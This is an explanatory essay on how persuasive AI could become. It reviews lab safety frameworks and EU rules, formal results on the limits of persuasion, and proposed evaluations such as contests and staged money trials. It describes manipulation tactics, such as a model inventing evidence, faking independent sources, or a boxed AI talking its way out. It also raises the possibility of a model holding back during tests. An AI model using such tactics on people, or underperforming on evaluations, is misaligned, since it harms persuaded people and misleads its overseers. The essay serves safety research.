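xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cybersecurity as a capability that people could use for good or ill. OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. Persuasion was one of the four risks it tracked in its first safety framework, in December 2023. The highest level there described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

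OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025. Its new framework focused on severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet the criteria. It argued that many persuasion risks needed solutions across society. It said it would continue to forbid the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate influence operations.

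This decision has some justification, because no ethics committee would approve an experiment to find out whether an AI can talk almost anyone into harming themselves. OpenAI could therefore never have shown directly that a model was below the company's old top level. But rules on misuse work mainly after release, once somebody notices the misuse, and victims of manipulation often don't notice it.

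Anthropic published a study of its models' persuasiveness in 2024. The thresholds in its 2025 safety policy covered weapons and the automation of AI research, but not persuasion. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive in both of Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments. Google, whose models were in the middle, did have a threshold for persuasion that year.

That difference could weaken Google's own safeguards. Under its framework, Google may release a model that has reached a CCL if rival models are similarly capable and have few protections, because the release would add little risk. If the most persuasive models on the market come from companies with no threshold, Google could use this argument to release a model that has crossed Google's threshold.

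European rules give developers a reason to assess manipulation even if their own frameworks don't cover it. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models should assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. The code focuses on influence over large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, and a sample of paid volunteers resembles neither group.

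The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some manipulative uses of AI. But as Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only where a technique causes, or is likely to cause, "significant harm". Experiments avoid causing such harm, so a regulator couldn't establish a breach from a persuasion score alone. It would have to find people the AI had harmed, or argue that an AI that can persuade participants to give up part of a £3 bonus could also persuade people to give up their savings. A count of manipulative tactics wouldn't be enough either, since those tactics often fail.

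The UK AI Security Institute, which is a research body and not a regulator, has so far contributed mainly to the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared models from several companies with one another and with expert humans. Google compared Gemini 3 Pro only with cards and an older Gemini. If Google defined its alert threshold as, for example, a lead over professional canvassers in the same conversation, an outside body could check whether a model had reached it.

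## Could anything set an upper limit on persuasive ability?

Economists have proved that persuasion has an upper limit when the listener reasons perfectly and knows how the persuader chooses what to reveal. Real people meet neither condition, so the limit may not hold for them. Researchers disagree about how much further a better persuader could move them. Several kinds of measurement could help settle this, but most are better at detecting strong persuasion than at ruling it out.

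### A judge who reasons perfectly

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts only if that chance rises to at least 50%. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full results honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

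Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of those implicated are innocent, so she puts each one's chance of guilt at 50%, which is just enough for her to convict all 60.

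No other investigation can do better, because a rational person's belief after seeing evidence must equal, on average, her belief before. If she expected the evidence to make her more confident of guilt on average, she should already be more confident. Let q be the share of cases in which she convicts. Her belief is at least 0.5 in those cases and at least 0 in the others, so it averages at least 0.5 × q. That average must equal 0.3, which gives

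0.5 × q ≤ 0.3, so q ≤ 0.6

If someone's starting belief is below the level they need to act, the highest possible chance of persuading them to act is their starting belief divided by that level. Suppose someone thinks there is a 2% chance that an investment scheme is honest and would join only if they were 80% sure. A persuader who follows the prosecutor's rules could get them to join at most 2.5% of the time. This would be a true upper bound because the formula doesn't depend on the persuader's intelligence.

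Persuasion experiments usually measure the average change in belief, and by that measure the prosecutor has no effect. The judge's average belief in guilt is 30% before the investigation and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30% after it. AI does shift average beliefs, even toward false claims, as it did in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) cites a standard result that evidence about a false claim may mislead a perfect reasoner in some cases but can't make her more confident in the claim on average. That result requires her to know how the persuader produces the evidence, and the participants in the conspiracy experiments didn't know that the AI was allowed to invent it.

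### Where real people differ from the judge

Most people also update their beliefs imperfectly. Azrieli and Das study a judge who moves only halfway to the belief that the evidence justifies. She starts out 25% sure the defendant is guilty and convicts at 50%. A perfect reasoner with the same starting belief and threshold would convict at most half the time. To get this judge to 50%, the prosecutor needs evidence that would take a perfect reasoner to 75%, so one report can bring about a conviction at most a third of the time (0.25/0.75).

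But the slow judge never completely rules out guilt, so the prosecutor can try again after a report that points to innocence. Over a long series of reports, the prosecutor might convict every guilty defendant. If the defendant is innocent, the judge's belief in guilt still can't rise above 25% on average, so it can reach 50% in at most half of those cases. The prosecutor can therefore convict at most 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%, of all defendants. The best achievable figure may be lower, but Azrieli and Das find it hard to calculate even for simple cases. Stubbornness protects this judge from one message but may make her easier to persuade over many, so a test with one short conversation could make her seem harder to persuade than she is.

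The limit disappears when people make a different mistake and treat coordinated sources as independent. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin study this mistake in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of ten websites gets it right 60% of the time. A reader knows this but doesn't know that one persuader controls all ten sites. When the claim is true, the persuader has all ten confirm it a third of the time. The rest of the time, four sites chosen at random confirm it and six deny it. Each site is still right with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6, as the reader expects.

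When the reader sees six denials and four confirmations, the two extra denials seem to make the odds (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25 to 1, against the claim, so the reader's belief in a true claim drops from 50% to 31%. By doing the reverse when the claim is false, the persuader misleads the reader this badly two thirds of the time. With a single website, the persuader could do this at most one third of the time, and with enough websites the share approaches 100%. Levy and her co-authors call this a worst case, because the persuader can use any number of sources and the reader never suspects that they are connected. Someone makes a similar mistake by treating an AI's 37 claims as independent evidence when the AI chose them all for one purpose.

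The table shows a persuader's highest possible success rate with three kinds of listener, all of whom start at 25% and act at 50%.

| Listener | One message | Any number of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | 50% | 50% |
| Moves halfway to the correct belief | 33% | At most 62.5% |
| Treats coordinated sources as independent | 50% | Close to 100% |

The perfect judge also has unlimited attention, so she immediately works out everything the evidence implies. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) considers a persuader who selects facts from a collection of true ones to raise someone's belief above a certain level. Each fact can change what the others imply, and 37 facts allow about 137 billion selections. Wojtowicz proves that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. But anyone shown a selection can easily check that it supports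 the conclusion. People can therefore be convinced by an argument they would never have put together themselves, even if every fact in it was public.

This result limits AI as well as humans, because some of the best selections may be too hard for any persuader to find. It also suggests how an AI could become far more persuasive than humans without lying, by searching through more selections. How much that would help is unclear, since the proof concerns the hardest cases and Wojtowicz points out that cherry-picking is sometimes easy.

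Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor can't pay the judge or otherwise change what she gains from her decision. But a fraudster who pretends to be in love gives the victim a new reason to send money, and no formula about beliefs limits how strong that reason can be.

### Are people vigilant or easily led?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are hard to mislead. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he argued that if listeners had usually lost out by believing others, they would have evolved to stop listening. Humans rely on what others tell them far more than other apes do, so he concludes that they must be fairly good at telling reliable information from unreliable. Mercier calls this ability open vigilance, and thinks people more often go wrong by rejecting true information than by accepting false information.

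*Don't Panic Yet*, a review by Simon and Altay, collects evidence that mass persuasion is weak. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections is zero. In another experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months but had only small effects on turnout. A meta-analysis with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people are good at spotting false news but tend to doubt true news too much.

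These are good reasons to doubt that AI-written advertisements will transform elections. They are weaker evidence about long private conversations, because voters pay little attention to most advertisements and an advertisement can't answer their objections. People also seem to be worse at spotting falsehoods in a chat than in the news. In the comparison of AI with expert humans, the share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to how dishonest persuadees thought that partner was.

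Mercier's own account allows for a very persuasive AI. He says that strong arguments can change minds dramatically, and that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more readers if he could answer each one's objections in person. An AI can answer objections from millions of people at once. Mercier expects this to have little effect, mainly because few people would give the AI the time. That would limit how many people an AI could persuade, but not how persuasive it could be to those who listen. He also said that he didn't know much about language models, and the interview took place before AI outperformed the debaters.

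Mercier's evolutionary argument also has a weakness, because vigilance evolved to deal with other humans. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared AI persuasion to junk food, which exploits tastes that once helped people eat well. Mercier replied that most overweight people eat only about 10% more calories than they need. But eating that much extra every day can make someone seriously overweight, and small errors of judgement might add up in the same way.

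People who expect much stronger persuasion often point to personal data. A company may hold years of someone's messages, while the debaters knew almost nothing about the strangers they argued with. The evidence on personalisation is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages adapted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, but they also cite the 2025 experiments in which personalisation added less than half a point. The 2025 experiments gave the models only a few facts about each person, so we can infer little from them about what years of private messages would add.

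Inconsistent preferences could also give a persuader influence. Someone may want lower taxes, better hospitals and less government debt, and their support for a policy may depend on which of these wishes a persuader links it to. In the extreme case, a person who would pay a little to swap A for B, B for C and C for A would keep paying only to end up with A again. This argument shows that a persuader could have some influence without giving the person any new information, but not how much. A rival could use the same inconsistency to push the person back.

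Even without new methods, an AI might outperform every human by combining their strengths. A preacher may win over someone whom a salesman would only annoy. An AI that could act like either one, depending on the listener, could persuade more people than either, even if it did no better than each of them with their ideal audience. The experiments so far haven't tested this, because researchers assigned participants to persuaders at random and the AI had little time to learn what kind of persuader would suit each participant.

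The essay *Levels of superpersuasion* ranks levels of persuasive ability, from an AI that is less persuasive than an ordinary person to one that can control every movement of a listener's body. Its author would be surprised if an AI became more persuasive than a very charismatic leader who could tailor the message to each of a great many followers. Even a superhuman chess program loses to a mediocre player if it starts with only half its pieces, and an AI that can send only 500 words may be similarly handicapped. Famous persuaders may have owed much of their success to circumstances. Rasputin's influence over Russia's last tsar and his wife, for example, depended on their belief that he could heal their son.

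The chess comparison is a good argument that an AI can't do everything with 500 words. But that limit comes from the number of words, so it would be higher for an AI that talked to someone every day for a year. We also have no good reason to think the most persuasive humans are close to the limit of what is possible. In typed chat they clearly aren't, since AI has already moved opinions several points further than they did.

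Some people have tried to settle the question with "AI box" games, in which one player pretends to be an AI locked inside a computer and uses only text to try to persuade another player to let it out. As the same essay points out, the players acting as guards knew that they were exchanging emails with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and that no real AI would escape. Giving in therefore had little consequence for them. Real prisoners generally can't talk their way out of prison. A guard's refusal in the game is no more informative about AI, because it shows only that one human failed to persuade another.

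### Simulated persuadees

Neither theory nor this dispute gives a number for how persuasive AI could be, so researchers need measurements. Whatever method they use, a low score shows an upper limit on a model's ability only if the testers prompted and trained the model as well as anyone could and it used its full ability during the test.

One option is to let an AI play the persuadee. Simulated people are cheap and nobody gets hurt, so researchers could test false romances or attempts to get someone's life savings. But simulated people may not behave like real ones. In tests by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics about twice as often with simulated people as with real ones, so the simulation was a poor guide even to the persuader's behavior. To find out whether simulated people change their minds as real ones do, researchers would have to test the same persuaders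 on both and compare the effect sizes.

Even if simulated people closely matched real ones, researchers could confirm the match only for persuaders they can test on real people. Suppose real people start at 50 and follow the logistic curve, while simulated people move by 25 × (1 − e^(−1.46d)) points, where d is the persuader's strength, and so never move more than 25. The two shifts differ by less than 1.5 points for every strength up to 0.6, which is about the strength of today's AI. But a persuader of strength 4 would move real people 48 points and simulated people only 25. Researchers who had checked the simulation against every existing persuader would still underestimate the new persuader's effect by almost half.

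Simulations could also overestimate an AI's persuasive ability, because an AI that practises on simulated people may learn tricks that don't work on humans. Simulations are most useful for finding promising methods, which researchers can then try on volunteers if the methods are safe enough. If a method works on the volunteers, the ability is real, but if none works, the researchers may have missed a method that works only on real people.

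### Setting persuaders against each other

In their paper on expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues note that contests of persuasion settle many of society's decisions, but in their experiments each person being persuaded heard only one side. Researchers could instead have two persuaders argue opposite sides to the same person and measure which way that person's opinion shifts.

A contest could still distinguish very strong persuaders after an ordinary test had reached its ceiling. On the logistic curve, persuaders of strength 4 and 8 get results only half a point apart when each talks separately to people who start at 80. If they argue against each other in front of people who start at 50, and their effects add up, the difference of 4 in strength moves the average answer 48 points toward the stronger persuader's side. A contest has no such advantage for today's persuaders, because strengths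 of 0.6 and 0.35 would produce a shift of about 6 points, roughly the gap that separate tests already find.

Real effects may not add up this simply. Two persuaders have to share the persuadee's reading time, so one might win by writing so much that the other's messages go unread. Some positions are also easier to defend, so researchers would need to have the persuaders swap sides. With enough contests, researchers could rate persuaders the way chess players are rated, on a scale with no upper limit.

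But a contest shows only which persuader is stronger. Two AIs might leave the average answer at 50 whether both were extremely persuasive or both were useless. To set an upper limit on an AI's ability, researchers would need an opponent of known strength, and nobody has measured the strength of persuaders far above today's level.

A more practical use of contests would be to measure how much protection a weaker persuader provides. If a human expert or an older AI model can stop a new model from misleading people, the new model's persuasive ability is less dangerous wherever such a defender is present. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning a defender to half of the people the new model tries to persuade. The result wouldn't apply to private conversations, where people hear only one side.

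### Trends, chat logs and incidents

Researchers could also extrapolate from existing models to future ones, though the single-message results showed that such forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. A trend can help researchers notice a model that scores much higher than expected, but it can't establish an upper limit on future ability because a new training method could break the trend.

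Chat logs and incident reports cover what experiments leave out, such as real savings, long relationships and people who never volunteered for a study. Victims' records of an AI slowly persuading them to hand over money would be strong evidence that this can happen. These sources lack a control group, but developers could partly make up for that by randomly giving some users a new model and comparing their later behavior with that of other users. Developers would need users' consent and data on outcomes outside the chat, such as purchases.

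Logs can also put an upper limit on how often serious manipulation happens. If investigators check n randomly chosen conversations and find no cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. If they check a million conversations, that limit is 3 per million. But if they would notice only one case in ten, the limit rises to 30 per million, and a service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 3,000 cases a day. Even a true rate of zero would show only that the model hadn't seriously manipulated anyone in ordinary use, and it might still be able to if someone told it to try.

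### Trials that raise the stakes in stages

Drug researchers often start with a small dose and raise it only after checking for harm. Persuasion researchers could do something similar with volunteers who agree to face a determined persuader. The eight-week trial of hidden arguments showed that thousands of people will use a chatbot platform for that long.

Each volunteer might receive £20 and promise not to give it back, knowing that an AI will try to persuade them to return it at some point in the next week. If an independent committee found no serious distress, the next group could receive £200 and face the AI for a month, and a later group £2,000 for six months. Other volunteers would face skilled human persuaders under the same conditions. This would be a more informative version of the AI box game, with real money, a human comparison and enough people to estimate how often the persuader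 succeeds.

Such a trial could detect persuasion far beyond the human level. If AI got the money from half the volunteers and the best humans got it from one in fifty, the difference would be clear without relying on slider ratings. The trial could also come closer than any other method to setting an upper bound. If the AI failed with all 300 volunteers in the last group, researchers could be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions was below 3/300, or 1%. Even that limit might be worrying, since 1% of a million users is 10,000 people.

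The volunteers would know that someone would try to persuade them, and such warnings have weakened AI's effect in other experiments. People who sign up for the trial may also be unusually confident that they can resist. Both factors would make the AI look less persuasive than it is against someone who suspects nothing. On the other hand, £2,000 from a researcher is easier to give up than £2,000 of savings. An ethics committee might also refuse the largest sums, because they could tempt people to take part against their better judgement.

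The safety rules could also prevent researchers from finding an upper bound. If the AI succeeded so often at the second stage that the committee stopped the trial, researchers would have only a lower bound on its ability. Staged trials can therefore set an upper bound for a weak persuader, but with a strong one they would probably end before reaching its limit.

### What a claim of limited ability would have to state

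A developer could defend a claim such as "After three months of work by a team paid by results, our model persuaded fewer than 1% of healthy British adults to give up £200 during a month of typed conversation." This claim specifies the population, the medium, the length of time, the stakes and how hard the persuader tried. The shorter claim "our model isn't dangerously persuasive" would also cover lonely pensioners, voice calls, year-long friendships and requests for a password, none of which the trial tested.

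The persuader's effort is the hardest condition to describe and the one developers are most likely to leave out. They would need to report how they instructed and trained the model, how many approaches they tried, whether the score was still rising when they stopped, and how they checked that the model wasn't holding back. If the last month of work had doubled the success rate, another month might well have raised it again, so a rate below 1% would be a poor guide to what a determined fraudster could achieve.

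The claim would also need a date, because anyone who can retrain the model or give it better instructions may make it more persuasive after the trial. The developer would have to repeat the trial whenever a much better method of doing this appeared, even if the model hadn't changed.
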